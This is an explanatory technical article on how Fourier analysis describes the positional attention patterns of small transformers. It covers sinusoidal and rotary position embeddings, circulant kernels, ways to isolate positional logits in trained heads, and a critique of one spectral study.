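# Fourier analysis of attention patterns in small transformers: why a few frequencies dominate

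## How can an attention pattern over positions be written as a sum of waves?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits or other symbols) and typically predicts the next token at every position. Its layers contain attention heads, which move information from some positions in the sequence to others. In some heads, the source of the information depends on what the tokens are, while in others it depends mostly on their positions. For example, a previous-token head takes information from one position back, almost regardless of which token is there.

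Fourier analysis rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. For an attention head, the list records how strongly the head favors each distance back in the sequence, and the analysis gives the size and shift of each wave. In many trained heads, a few waves account for most of this pattern. Small transformers, which have one or a few layers and are often trained on toy tasks, are good for studying why, because researchers can check an explanation against every weight in the model.

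### Queries, keys and attention weights

The transformer comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. At each position a head multiplies the token's current vector by three trained matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and so obtains a query, a key and a value. For a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ it then computes a single number, the attention logit:

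$$\ell_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates in a query or key. The division by $\sqrt{d}$ stops the dot products from growing with the size of the head. A function called softmax then converts each query's logits into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\ell_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{\ell_{im}}}$$

The head's output at position $i$ is the weighted average of the value vectors, using these weights. A model that predicts the next token must not have access to that token, so a causal mask sets the logit of every later key to $-\infty$ before the softmax, which makes the weight on that key zero.

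Take a head on four positions whose logit is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ for the key one step back and 0 for every other key. The exponentials are 3 and 1, and the attention matrix follows by division:

| Query position | Key 0 | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The logits in this head depend only on the offset $r = i - j$, the distance from the query back to the key. The attention weights also depend on the query's position, because later queries divide their attention among more keys. For example, the key one step back has a weight of 3/4 in one row and 1/2 in another. This is one reason to do the Fourier analysis on logits. Little is lost, since softmax preserves the order of the logits within a row, and *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) justifies the same choice this way.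 The part of the logits that depends on positions, but not on the tokens at those positions, is the head's positional kernel.

### The discrete Fourier transform of a row

Suppose a positional kernel has the values $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_{n-1}$ at offsets $0$ to $n-1$. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites them as a constant plus waves that complete a whole number of cycles over the $n$ offsets:

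$$s_r = c + \sum_{k=1}^{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor} A_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k r}{n} + \varphi_k\right)$$

The frequency of wave $k$ is $\omega = 2\pi k/n$ radians per position, its amplitude $A_k$ is its size, and its phase $\varphi_k$ fixes where its peaks lie. To find the amplitude and phase, multiply the row by a cosine and by a sine of that frequency and add up:

$$a_k = \frac{2}{n}\sum_r s_r \cos\frac{2\pi k r}{n}, \qquad b_k = \frac{2}{n}\sum_r s_r \sin\frac{2\pi k r}{n}$$

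Every other wave on the list cancels out of these sums, so they give the amplitude $A_k = \sqrt{a_k^2 + b_k^2}$ and the phase, which is the angle with cosine $a_k/A_k$ and sine $-b_k/A_k$. When $n$ is even, the fastest wave alternates in sign from one offset to the next, has no sine part, and has a factor of $1/n$. The conversion loses no information. For $n = 8$, the eight values become eight other numbers, which are one constant, three amplitudes, three phases, and the size of the alternating wave.

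A cosine peaks where its argument is zero, so wave $k$ peaks at offset $r = -\varphi_k/\omega$ and again after each wavelength $2\pi/\omega$. The phase therefore sets the offset where the wave peaks. For example, a wave with $\varphi_k = -\omega$ peaks at offset 1 whatever its frequency.

The squared amplitudes make up the spectrum, and they obey an accounting rule. Apart from the constant and the alternating wave,

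$$\sum_r s_r^2 = \frac{n}{2}\sum_k A_k^2$$

so each frequency owns a definite share of the row's total power. The reason is Pythagoras's theorem in $n$ dimensions. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, use the same cosines and sines, scaled by $\sqrt{2/n}$, as a set of perpendicular unit vectors, and in any such set the squared coordinates of a vector add up to its squared length. The constant $c$ would contribute $nc^2$, but for attention it is idle: adding the same number to every logit in a row multiplies every exponential by the same factor, and the softmax divides it out again.

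An example on eight offsets shows all of this at once. Let the logits be

$$s_r = 2\cos\frac{2\pi r}{8} + \cos\frac{4\pi (r-1)}{8}$$

The first wave has frequency $k=1$, amplitude 2 and phase 0. The second has $k=2$, amplitude 1 and phase $-\pi/2$, so it peaks at offsets 1 and 5.

| Offset | First wave | Second wave | Logit | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.32 |
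| 1 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 2.41 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −1.41 | −1.00 | −2.41 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −2.00 | 0.00 | −2.00 | 0.01 |
| 5 | −1.41 | 1.00 | −0.41 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 1.41 | −1.00 | 0.41 | 0.07 |

The squared logits sum to 20. The first wave supplies $\frac{8}{2}\cdot 2^2 = 16$ of that and the second $\frac{8}{2}\cdot 1^2 = 4$, or 80% and 20% of the power. Yet the smaller wave decides where the peak falls. With the first wave alone, the weights at offsets 0 and 1 would be 0.41 and 0.23, and the head would mostly attend to its own position. (These shares describe the logits. Softmax is not linear, so the weights also contain frequencies that the logits lack.)

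### Waves from position vectors

The DFT can write any list of numbers as a sum of waves, even a random list, so doing this for a kernel is no evidence that the head computes with waves. In two common designs, though, waves are built into the arithmetic.

Attention by itself does not account for the order of tokens. If two keys swap places, their logits swap with them and nothing else changes, so a model needs another source of information about position. Vaswani and colleagues added a position vector to each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. Their position vectors consist of sines and cosines at many frequencies, with wavelengths in a geometric progression from $2\pi$ to $10{,}000 \cdot 2\pi$ positions.

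At frequency $\omega$, position $i$ contributes the pair $(\cos \omega i, \sin \omega i)$, a point on a circle that rotates by $\omega$ with each token. Moving $\delta$ positions along the sequence therefore rotates the point by $\omega\delta$, as the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) derives from the angle-sum identities. Vaswani and colleagues chose position vectors made of these pairs because they guessed this property would make it easy for a model to learn to attend by relative position.

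Here is how a head can use the property. Let $W_K$ copy the pair into the key with a scale factor $\beta$, and let $W_Q$ copy it into the query with a scale factor $\alpha$ and a rotation by a fixed angle $\varphi$:

$$q_i = \alpha\,(\cos(\omega i + \varphi),\ \sin(\omega i + \varphi)), \qquad k_j = \beta\,(\cos \omega j,\ \sin \omega j)$$

The dot product of two vectors in a plane is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so

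$$q_i \cdot k_j = \alpha\beta \cos(\omega i + \varphi - \omega j) = A\cos(\omega r + \varphi), \qquad A = \alpha\beta$$

The absolute positions have dropped out, leaving a single wave in the offset, whose phase $\varphi$ is the angle that the trained matrices put between query and key. A previous-token head needs $\varphi = -\omega$, so that the query at position 7 carries the point for position 6 and exactly matches the key there. In a set of exercises from Transformer Circuits, a site about reverse-engineering transformers, the reader builds this head by hand, first selecting the present position and then the previous one. The hint for the second step is a two-dimensional rotation.

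*Momentum Attention* (2026) expands the logit for the case where sine and cosine vectors are added directly to the query and the key, without the rotation. The expansion has four terms: content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. The last is $\sum_m \cos(\omega_m (i-j))$, where every wave has zero phase and therefore peaks at offset 0.

A trained head's scores may depend on more than the offset between positions. Any $2\times 2$ matrix between the two pairs is the sum of a scaled rotation and a scaled reflection, and the reflection contributes a term $\cos(\omega(i+j) + \psi)$, which depends on the *sum* of the two positions. Matrices that mix different frequencies add further terms that don't depend on the offset alone. So a head can use sine and cosine vectors to form an offset-only kernel, but training may not produce one.

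Learned position vectors guarantee even less. The model stores a separate vector for each absolute position and trains these vectors with the other weights. The part of the logit that comes from positions alone is $p_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, p_j/\sqrt{d}$, which could favour offset 3 at one query and offset 6 at the next. The vectors start without any wave structure, so any waves that appear come from training. Vaswani and colleagues tried both kinds of vector and got nearly identical translation quality.

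### Waves from rotary embedding

Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, puts the rotation into the head itself. It adds nothing to the token embeddings. Each head splits the $d$ coordinates of its queries and keys into $d/2$ pairs, and just before the dot product it rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. As *AdaRoPE* (2026) sets out the standard version, pair $f$ turns by

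$$\omega_f = b^{-2f/d}, \qquad f = 0, \dots, \tfrac{d}{2}-1$$

radians per token, with $b$ typically 10,000. Each frequency pair keeps its own fixed $\omega_f$ throughout training.

The derivation takes one step. Suppose that before the rotation the query's pair has length $|q_f|$ and points at angle $\alpha_f$, and the key's pair has length $|k_f|$ and points at angle $\beta_f$. After the rotation the angles are $\alpha_f + \omega_f i$ and $\beta_f + \omega_f j$. The pair's contribution to the dot product is therefore

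$$|q_f|\,|k_f| \cos\big(\omega_f (i - j) + \alpha_f - \beta_f\big) = A_f \cos(\omega_f r + \varphi_f)$$

with $A_f = |q_f||k_f|$ and $\varphi_f = \alpha_f - \beta_f$. This is the same formula as for the position vectors, and this time the terms in $i+j$ cannot arise. The whole logit is the sum over all pairs, divided by $\sqrt{d}$. *TriAttention* (2026), a paper on saving memory in large language models, derives the same expression and reads the distance preferences of heads from it.

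RoPE fixes the frequencies, but the amplitudes and phases depend on the query and key vectors, and so on the tokens. *Phase-Aligned RoPE for Mixed-Resolution Diffusion Transformer* (2025) describes this dependence for image-generating models. Distance alone does not determine the favoured position either. *LLM Biases* (2026) compares two keys with identical content at different distances and finds that which one gets the higher logit depends on the amplitudes and phases. A RoPE head has a positional kernel in the strict sense only if its queries and keys stay nearly the same from token to token, at least in the pairs that matter.

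Measurements in large language models suggest that this is often close to true. *TriAttention* divided the length of the average query or key vector by the average length of the vectors, a ratio that equals 1 when all the vectors point the same way. In Qwen3-8B, the ratio exceeded 0.95 in about 90% of heads. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) studied slash heads, whose weights concentrate at one fixed offset, and found that their logits are approximately a sum of waves at the RoPE frequencies that depends only on $i - j$. These results may not hold in small models, which have different training data and far fewer heads.

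Wendler (2025), in *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)*, builds a previous-token head for RoPE by hand, and it is a useful picture of many waves working together. He assumes that one coordinate of every token's vector is constant. From that coordinate $W_K$ makes the same key, $(1, 0, 1, 0, \dots)$, at every position, and $W_Q$ makes the same vector turned back by one step and multiplied by a factor $\alpha$. Before the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the logit at offset $r$ is

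$$\alpha \sum_f \cos\big(\omega_f (r-1)\big)$$

All the waves peak at offset 1, where their sum reaches its maximum of $\alpha d/2$. The fast waves drop soonest on either side, but the sum falls only slightly at the neighboring offsets. With $d = 64$, $b = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 1$, it is 32 at offset 1 and about 30.9 at offsets 0 and 2. The construction therefore needs a large $\alpha$ to widen the gap until the softmax puts almost all its weight on the previous token. Wendler remarks that real previous-token heads usually look like his version with $\alpha = 100$.

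The gap is small because most of the waves change little over short distances. In a head with $d = 64$, the fastest pair has a wavelength of about 6.3 tokens and the slowest about 47,000. On a sequence of 128 tokens, 21 of the 32 pairs do not complete one cycle. The DFT of 128 offsets instead uses wavelengths of 128, 64, 42.7 and so on down to 2. *TriAttention* calls its sum only analogous to Fourier synthesis because RoPE's frequencies follow a geometric progression, while the DFT's are whole multiples of one base frequency. RoPE waves are generally not orthogonal over a finite range of offsets, so their squared amplitudes do not add up to the power of the row as they do in the DFT.

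### Toeplitz and circulant kernels

So far the waves have described one row of logits. Whether they also describe the whole matrix depends on its shape. If the logits depend only on the offset, the matrix has the same value all the way along each diagonal, and mathematicians call it a Toeplitz matrix. A circulant matrix is a Toeplitz matrix that also wraps around, so that stepping off one end of the sequence leads back in at the other. With four positions:

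$$C = \begin{pmatrix} c_0 & c_3 & c_2 & c_1 \\ c_1 & c_0 & c_3 & c_2 \\ c_2 & c_1 & c_0 & c_3 \\ c_3 & c_2 & c_1 & c_0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_{ij} = c_{(i-j) \bmod n}$$

For such a matrix the Fourier waves are exact eigenvectors: multiplying a wave by $C$ returns the same wave, rescaled. The proof by Gray, in *Toeplitz and Circulant Matrices*, guesses the answer and checks it. Take a complex number $\rho$ with $\rho^n = 1$, namely $\rho = \cos\frac{2\pi k}{n} + \sqrt{-1}\,\sin\frac{2\pi k}{n}$. Its successive powers $1, \rho, \rho^2, \dots$ trace out wave $k$, with the cosine as real part and the sine as imaginary part. Feed that wave into the matrix and substitute $r = (i - j) \bmod n$:

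$$\sum_j c_{(i-j)\bmod n}\, \rho^{\,j} = \sum_{r=0}^{n-1} c_r\, \rho^{\,i-r} = \Big(\sum_{r=0}^{n-1} c_r\, \rho^{-r}\Big)\, \rho^{\,i}$$

The wrap-around doesn't change the result, because $\rho^n = 1$ makes an exponent of $-1$ equivalent to $n-1$. The bracketed expression does not depend on $i$, so it is the eigenvalue. It is also the DFT of the kernel at frequency $k$. For the waves between the constant and the alternating one, its magnitude is $nA_k/2$ and its angle is the phase $\varphi_k$. The $n \times n$ matrix is therefore described by $n$ eigenvalues, and it multiplies each wave by its eigenvalue without mixing frequencies.

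In real numbers, the kernel turns a cosine over key positions into a cosine of the same frequency with a new amplitude and a shift. Ricci and colleagues state the result for symmetric circulant matrices, where there is no shift and plain cosines and sines are enough. Attention kernels are usually asymmetric. For example, a previous-token head favours the position one step back and never the one a step forward. Decomposing such kernels requires complex waves, or equivalently a cosine and a sine handled together at each frequency.

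Diagonal form also makes a chain of heads easy to analyze. Two previous-token heads in successive layers can move information two positions, and another of the Transformer Circuits exercises builds such a "virtual attention head". If both attention-weight matrices were circulant, their eigenvalues would multiply, and their phases of $-\omega$ each would add to $-2\omega$, the phase of a head that attends two positions back.

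A causal sequence does not wrap around, so position 0 has no previous token to attend to. The DFT of the kernel as a list of $n$ numbers remains exact, but the claim about the matrix becomes approximate.

Suppose a head's kernel has a short reach $m$, so that at every position it gives the same fixed weights to offsets 0 to $m$ and nothing to larger offsets. Its attention matrix then differs from the circulant version only in the first $m$ rows, where the circulant matrix also puts weight on tokens at the end of the sequence. With 128 positions and a reach of 8, this affects 36 of the circulant matrix's 1,152 nonzero entries. Gray shows that for a fixed reach the average squared difference per row goes to zero as the sequence grows. Zhu and Wakin (2016), in *On the Asymptotic Equivalence*, prove a similar statement without limiting the reach, but only for Hermitian matrices (symmetric ones,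 if the entries are real), and causal attention is not symmetric.

Two matrices that are close in this sense can still have very different eigenvalues. In a perfect previous-token head on $n$ positions, the first token attends to itself because nothing comes before it, and every other row matches the circulant version. The causal matrix is zero above the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, a single 1 and $n-1$ zeros. The eigenvalues of the circulant version are evenly spaced around the unit circle. "Approximately circulant" is therefore safer to read as a statement about what the matrix does to a wave at queries well inside the sequence. For a head that spreads its attention over the whole context, $m$ is close to $n$, so hardly any query is far enough inside for this to apply.

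## How is the expansion computed for a trained head?

The formulas so far start from a finished kernel, with one logit per offset. A trained head's logits depend on both tokens and positions, so most of the work is isolating the positional part before applying a transform. The method depends on where the model stores position. Learned position vectors are mixed with the token embeddings, and averaging over many texts recovers them. RoPE keeps position in the rotation, so the queries and keys give an amplitude and a phase for each frequency pair. One can also transform the attention weights directly, regardless of the model's design, but then position and content stay mixed.

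### Averaging activations over many texts

For models with learned position vectors, Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the vector at position $t$ of text $c$ into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean over all texts and positions, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the mean at position $t$ minus $\mu$, $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the mean of text $c$ minus $\mu$, and the residual is what remains. The procedure for a single head is as follows.

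1. Run the model on many texts of the same length and record the vectors that enter the head. Record them after layer normalization, which rescales each vector before the head receives it. From there on, the logit is a plain matrix product.
2. Average over texts at each position. This gives $m_t = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t$.
3. Compute $P_{ij} = m_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, m_j/\sqrt{d}$ for every pair of positions.
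4. Take the two-dimensional Fourier transform of $P$, or average $P$ along its diagonals and transform the resulting list.

The second step assumes that content averages out at each position. This is roughly true for long texts cut at arbitrary points, but it may not be true in a toy task with a fixed format. If an equals sign is always at position 2, then $m_2$ also encodes the equals sign, and the "positional" part of the logits includes the head's response to that symbol. Using random tokens would separate position from content, but the model wasn't trained on such inputs.

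It matters that the averaging comes before the multiplication. Write $\mathrm{cvec} = \mathrm{ctx} + \mathrm{resid}$ for the non-positional part, as Song and Zhong do, and $M$ for $W_Q^\top W_K/\sqrt{d}$. The average logit over texts is then

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_c h_{c,i}^\top M\, h_{c,j} = m_i^\top M\, m_j + \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \mathrm{cvec}_{c,i}^\top M\, \mathrm{cvec}_{c,j}$$

The last term can be nonzero. Words tend to recur soon after they first appear, so a head that matches identical tokens has higher average logits at short offsets even if it has no information about position. Averaging the activations first leaves this term out.

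For individual texts, the logit also contains position-with-content and content-with-position terms. Song and Zhong plot the four terms separately for GPT-2, which lets them distinguish heads that they could not tell apart from an attention map alone. They looked at induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time. In these heads, attention to neighbouring tokens came mostly from the position-with-position term, while attention to identical tokens, or to the tokens after them, came from the content-with-content term.

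The global mean $\mu$ affects attention through the term $\mu^\top M\, \mathrm{pos}_j$, a preference for certain key positions that all queries share. The terms $\mathrm{pos}_i^\top M \mu$ and $\mu^\top M \mu$ are constant within each row, so the softmax removes them. Song and Zhong ignore $\mu$ in their basic decomposition but restore it when they check where each row peaks.

With $C$ independent texts, the power of the leftover content in each average falls as $1/C$. This leftover content varies irregularly from position to position and adds a roughly flat floor to the spectrum. To check whether there are enough texts, one can split them in half and compute a spectrum from each half, since a peak that appears in only one is noise. Song and Zhong used 6,400 sequences, mostly of 512 tokens. They dropped the first token, which attracts a large share of attention in many heads, and the final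 layer's vectors, whose positional part is usually small.

### From a matrix to a spectrum

The two-dimensional transform uses one frequency for query positions and another for key positions:

$$\hat P_{kl} = \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, e^{-2\pi\sqrt{-1}\,(ki+lj)/n}$$

For a circulant kernel, every entry of the transform is zero except those where $k + l$ is 0 or $n$, and these entries are $n$ times the DFT of the kernel. Position vectors can also produce terms that depend on $i + j$, which appear where $k = l$. The share of power on the line $k + l = n$ therefore measures how close the matrix is to circulant.

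In a causal model, half of $P$ describes keys that come after the query. The mask discards those logits, so training doesn't directly constrain them, but the transform gives them the same weight as the rest. The DFT also treats the last position as a neighbour of the first. A kernel that falls steadily with distance therefore has a jump where the ends meet, which adds power at all frequencies.

Song and Zhong avoid the jump with a discrete cosine transform, which reflects the matrix at its edges before transforming it. Its waves have fixed phases, so a wave with a different phase spreads over several coefficients. The transform suits their question of how much of the pattern is smooth, but it's less suitable for finding the offset at which a particular wave peaks.

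Averaging along diagonals is simpler and can leave out the masked half, but it can distort the kernel. If the logits are $s_{i-j} + 0.1\,i$, the second term is the same for all keys in a row, so it has no effect on attention. But large offsets occur only at late queries, where $0.1\,i$ is large, so the term raises the diagonal averages by 0.05 per offset. Over 128 positions, this adds a spurious rise of 6.35 to the kernel, which appears in the DFT as low-frequency components.

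The remedy is to choose a largest offset $R$ and use only queries at position $R$ or later. The value at each offset is then an average over the same queries, so the row constants add the same amount to every average. With 128 positions and $R = 63$, each average covers 65 queries. Starting one query later also leaves out the first token.

### Position and content in GPT-2 Small

The first layer doesn't require averaging over texts, because its input is a token embedding plus a position vector. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) uses this to split the first layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters and 12 heads per layer. The only obstacle is layer normalization, which divides the sum by its length, and that length depends on both vectors.

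Gibson approximates this length in two ways. For the content part of the key, he replaces the key's own position vector with the query's, which is accurate for nearby keys because the lengths vary slowly with position. For the positional part, he uses a typical embedding length for all tokens. This works tolerably because token embeddings and position vectors are nearly perpendicular in GPT-2 Small, with cosine similarities below 0.15. The key then becomes a sum of a positional and a content part, and so does the logit. Since the softmax exponentiates the logits, the attention weight becomes a product:

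$$a_{ni} = \frac{\mathrm{pos}_{n,i}\ \mathrm{content}_{n,i}}{\sum_j \mathrm{pos}_{n,j}\ \mathrm{content}_{n,j}}$$

Suppose three keys have positional factors 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If their content factors are 1, 4 and 1, the products are 0.6, 1.2 and 0.1, and the attention weights are 0.32, 0.63 and 0.05. The second key gets the largest weight because of its content factor, even though the first key has a larger positional factor.

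To test the split, Gibson compared the reconstructed attention patterns with the true ones on 100 web texts. For the six heads he studied, the approximation typically moved about 5% of the attention to the wrong keys. The content factors can be large even when the split is accurate, so a 5% error does not mean that position explains 95% of attention. All six heads attend broadly, so the figure may not hold for heads that attend only to the last few tokens.

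Gibson normalizes the positional factors to sum to one and calls the result the head's positional kernel. The kernel gives the attention weights the head would produce if all keys had the same content. Taking its logarithm recovers the positional logits, up to an additive constant that doesn't matter, and these logits can be used as the input to a DFT.

He finds three kernel shapes across all 12 heads. Some kernels concentrate on nearby tokens, some decay slowly over hundreds of positions, and some are almost uniform. The kernels mostly keep their shape as the query moves along the sequence and depend only weakly on the query token, so a single list of logits per offset describes the positional part of a head in this layer fairly well. The nearly uniform kernels consist almost entirely of the constant term, so expressing their remaining power as percentages would only magnify noise.

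The approximation seems accurate enough for later computations in the model. Gibson replaced the kernels of the six broad heads with one shared kernel and held their softmax denominators fixed. He used the result to predict how much the heads contribute to neurons that respond to the topic or style of a text. Over 1,000 texts, the median correlation between the predicted and true contributions was 0.95.

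He does not extend the split to RoPE. RoPE rotates the content of the key, so position and content no longer separate into two factors. For example, a head could prefer one token over another at even positions and reverse the preference at odd positions. A preliminary look at Pythia, a family of language models that use RoPE, did not rule out such behaviour.

### Reading amplitudes from a RoPE head

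A RoPE head does offer a separate wave for every query and key. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, write the contribution of pair $m$ to the logit, before the division by $\sqrt d$, as

$$s^{(m)}_{ij} = a_{ij,m}\cos(\omega_m r) + b_{ij,m}\sin(\omega_m r)$$

$$a_{ij,m} = q_1k_1 + q_2k_2, \qquad b_{ij,m} = q_1k_2 - q_2k_1$$

where $(q_1,q_2)$ and $(k_1,k_2)$ are the pair's coordinates before rotation. The amplitude $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ and the phase follow from $a$ and $b$ as in the DFT. For $q = (2,1)$ and $k = (1,1)$, this gives $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, so the amplitude is 3.16 and the phase is −0.32. If the pair turns by 0.1 radians per token, the wave peaks at offset 3.2.

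The first step is to find out which coordinates the model pairs. Some implementations rotate neighbouring coordinates together, while others, as *Why Attention Patterns Exist* describes, pair coordinate $m$ with $m + d/2$. Both conventions let a model compute the same things, but using the wrong one for the expansion combines coordinates that rotate at different speeds, which makes $a$ and $b$ meaningless. Pythia rotates only a quarter of each head's coordinates, so the rest contribute no waves.

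*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) found that a summary of the frequency pairs in language models with RoPE correlated with previous-token behaviour at 0.42 to 0.53. As a control, it repeated the calculation on three models without RoPE, which have no real frequency pairs, and found no significant correlation.

To describe a head with one number per frequency, Wu and colleagues average the squared amplitude over texts and pairs of tokens:

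$$E_m = \mathbb{E}\big[a_{ij,m}^2 + b_{ij,m}^2\big]$$

They call this the energy of the frequency and divide it by the total to get an energy spectrum, which they use to ask whether the span of a task decides which frequencies a head uses. Earlier work compared the lengths of the query and key vectors in each pair. The two measures are closely related because a pair's amplitude is the product of its query and key lengths, so $a^2 + b^2 = |q|^2|k|^2$.

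If training makes a pair's queries ten times longer and its keys ten times shorter, the logits and the energy $E_m$ stay the same, but a plot of query lengths would show a large new peak. This is a good reason to prefer the energy. However, squaring makes the energy sensitive to outliers. One key ten times as long as 99 others nearly doubles the average squared key length.

A large $E_m$ does not by itself show that the head has a positional preference, because the energy ignores phase. If half of the token pairs produce the wave $\cos \omega r$ and the other half produce $-\cos \omega r$, the energy is 1 but the average wave is zero. To find the part that survives averaging, average $a$ and $b$ first and square afterwards:

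$$K_m = \mathbb{E}[a_{ij,m}]^2 + \mathbb{E}[b_{ij,m}]^2$$

$K_m$ never exceeds $E_m$. If the ratio $K_m/E_m$ is near 1, the wave is nearly the same for all tokens, so the head has a positional kernel at that frequency. If the ratio is near 0, the wave depends on content.

### Why the energies of slow pairs overlap

Unlike the DFT's waves, RoPE's waves are not orthogonal over a finite sequence, so multiplying two of them together and summing over the positions does not give zero. The sum is relatively small for fast pairs but large for slow ones.

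In a head with $d = 64$ and $b = 10{,}000$ on 128 positions, each pair turns at about 75% of the speed of the one before. The two fastest pairs turn by 1 and 0.75 radians per token, so they drift out of phase within a few tokens, and the correlation between their cosines over the sequence is about 0.02. Halfway down the list, two neighbouring pairs turn by 0.01 and 0.0075 radians per token. Neither completes a quarter of a cycle over the sequence, so both cosines fall gradually from their peak, and their correlation exceeds 0.999.

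Waves this similar can cancel almost perfectly. Consider

$$10\cos(0.01\,r) - 17.8\cos(0.0075\,r)$$

Over the 128 offsets, the first wave changes by about 7.0 and the second by about 7.5, but their sum changes by less than 0.5. The energies are 100 and 317, so a spectrum of $E_m$ would show two strong frequencies in a head whose logits barely depend on distance. When slow waves are in phase, they reinforce one another, and the logits depend on distance more strongly than you would expect from the waves' separate energies.

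The energy of a slow pair can be misleading even without cancellation. The slowest pair in this head turns by only 0.017 radians over the whole 128-token sequence, so a wave that starts at its peak changes by about 0.01% of its amplitude. $E_m$ counts the full amplitude, which makes the pair's energy almost useless as evidence about position over that range. The pair can still matter, because $a_{ij}$ varies with the tokens and the pair acts much like an ordinary comparison of content.

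So the energy spectrum should be shown with the kernel itself, summed over pairs and plotted by offset. *AdaRoPE* shows each pair's contribution as a heatmap over distance, where a slow pair appears as a nearly even stripe. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) removes one pair's contribution from the logits, recomputes the softmax, and measures the change in the whole attention distribution. The paper applies this score to Qwen3-4B, a large language model. The score ignores constants, which have no effect on attention. Cancellation is still a problem, because removing one of two opposing waves leaves the other unbalanced and causes a large change.

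### Transforming measured attention weights

Attention weights are available in any transformer, whatever its position scheme. The basic procedure is to take a head's row of weights for one query, multiply it by a window (a curve that fades to zero at both ends), apply the DFT, and average the spectra over texts. Each choice in this procedure changes the final spectrum.

Using weights instead of logits makes the largest difference. Suppose the logits are a single wave of amplitude 2 that completes a whole number of cycles. The softmax exponentiates the wave, which narrows its peaks and flattens its troughs, so the weights also contain waves at multiples of the original frequency. Excluding the constant, 83% of the power in the weights is at the original frequency and 16% is at double that frequency. At amplitude 5, only 57% is at the original frequency. A sharply focused head can therefore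 look much less Fourier-sparse in its weights than in its logits.

The order of averaging also matters. If a head attends to the last comma, its peak moves from text to text. Averaging the rows by offset before transforming smooths out most of this effect, while averaging the power spectra keeps it, because squared amplitudes don't depend on the peak's position. Neither order removes the influence of content entirely, because some kinds of tokens occur more often at certain distances.

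A spike at one position adds equal power to every frequency, so a large attention weight on the first token raises the whole spectrum. It's best to drop that token before the transform and divide the remaining weights by their sum, which gives the weights the softmax would have produced without that key. The causal mask also makes rows differ in length, and using the same range of offsets for every query solves this, as before.

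The window is there to reduce spectral leakage. A wave that completes a whole number of cycles in the sequence appears at one DFT frequency. Any other wave spreads over many. RoPE's fastest pair has a period of $2\pi$ tokens, which does not divide 128, so it completes 20.37 cycles in a sequence of that length. The DFT divides its power as follows, with and without a Hann window, which has the formula $\sin^2(\pi t/(n-1))$:

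| Cycles per sequence | No window | Hann window |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 4% |
| 20 | 62% | 56% |
| 21 | 22% | 40% |
| 22 | 3% | 1% |
| All others | 8% | under 0.1% |

Without a window, a single wave looks like two main frequencies and a long tail. The window removes the tail but broadens the peak. Zero padding, which adds zeros to the end of the row, samples the same spectrum at more frequencies. This makes the plot smoother but doesn't help distinguish two waves with similar frequencies.

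In causal attention, if the row ends at the query, the most recent tokens lie at the edge of the Hann window, where it is nearly zero. With 128 positions, the window multiplies the weight at offset 1 by 0.0006 and the weight at offset 8 by 0.04, so the pattern of a previous-token head would almost disappear.

### What the wavelet study measured

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *Beyond Position*, applied a Hann window, zero padding and the DFT to the attention weights of seven language models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters, run on 500 Wikipedia sequences. The lowest quarter of the frequency range held 60–80% of the power, the middle half 15–25%, and the highest quarter 5–15%. They also used wavelets, which are short waves, to measure how strong each frequency is and where in a sequence it occurs. They conclude that RoPE models learn to process text at several scales, much like a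 wavelet transform.

The band shares are weak evidence for this. A completely uniform row has all its power in the constant term, which lies in the lowest band, and Ruscio and colleagues describe no step that removes it. In their measurements of a Pythia model, the lowest band held 77% of the power before any training, probably because attention was nearly uniform. Its share fell to 43% after 1,000 steps and rose to 60% by the end of training, so attention was less concentrated at low frequencies in the trained model than at random initialization.

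The same applies to their measure of frequency selectivity, the highest peak in the spectrum divided by the rest of the power. It was 0.76 in the untrained model and 0.83 in the smallest trained Pythia model, which has 14 million parameters. They attribute the 0.83 to specialization forced by limited capacity, but flat attention could also produce it. Their selectivity values for Pythia 6.9B also differ between tables, with 0.45 at the end of the training table and 0.56 in the table that compares model sizes.

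Two further results offered as evidence for wavelets would probably hold even if the heads did not use wavelets. The wavelet coefficients reproduce the attention rows almost perfectly, but the transform is invertible and would do this for any list of numbers. Heads with narrow attention patterns also tend to have broad spectra, and vice versa. This is a mathematical property of Fourier transforms, so heads that differ only in width would show it even if they had learned nothing about frequency in training.

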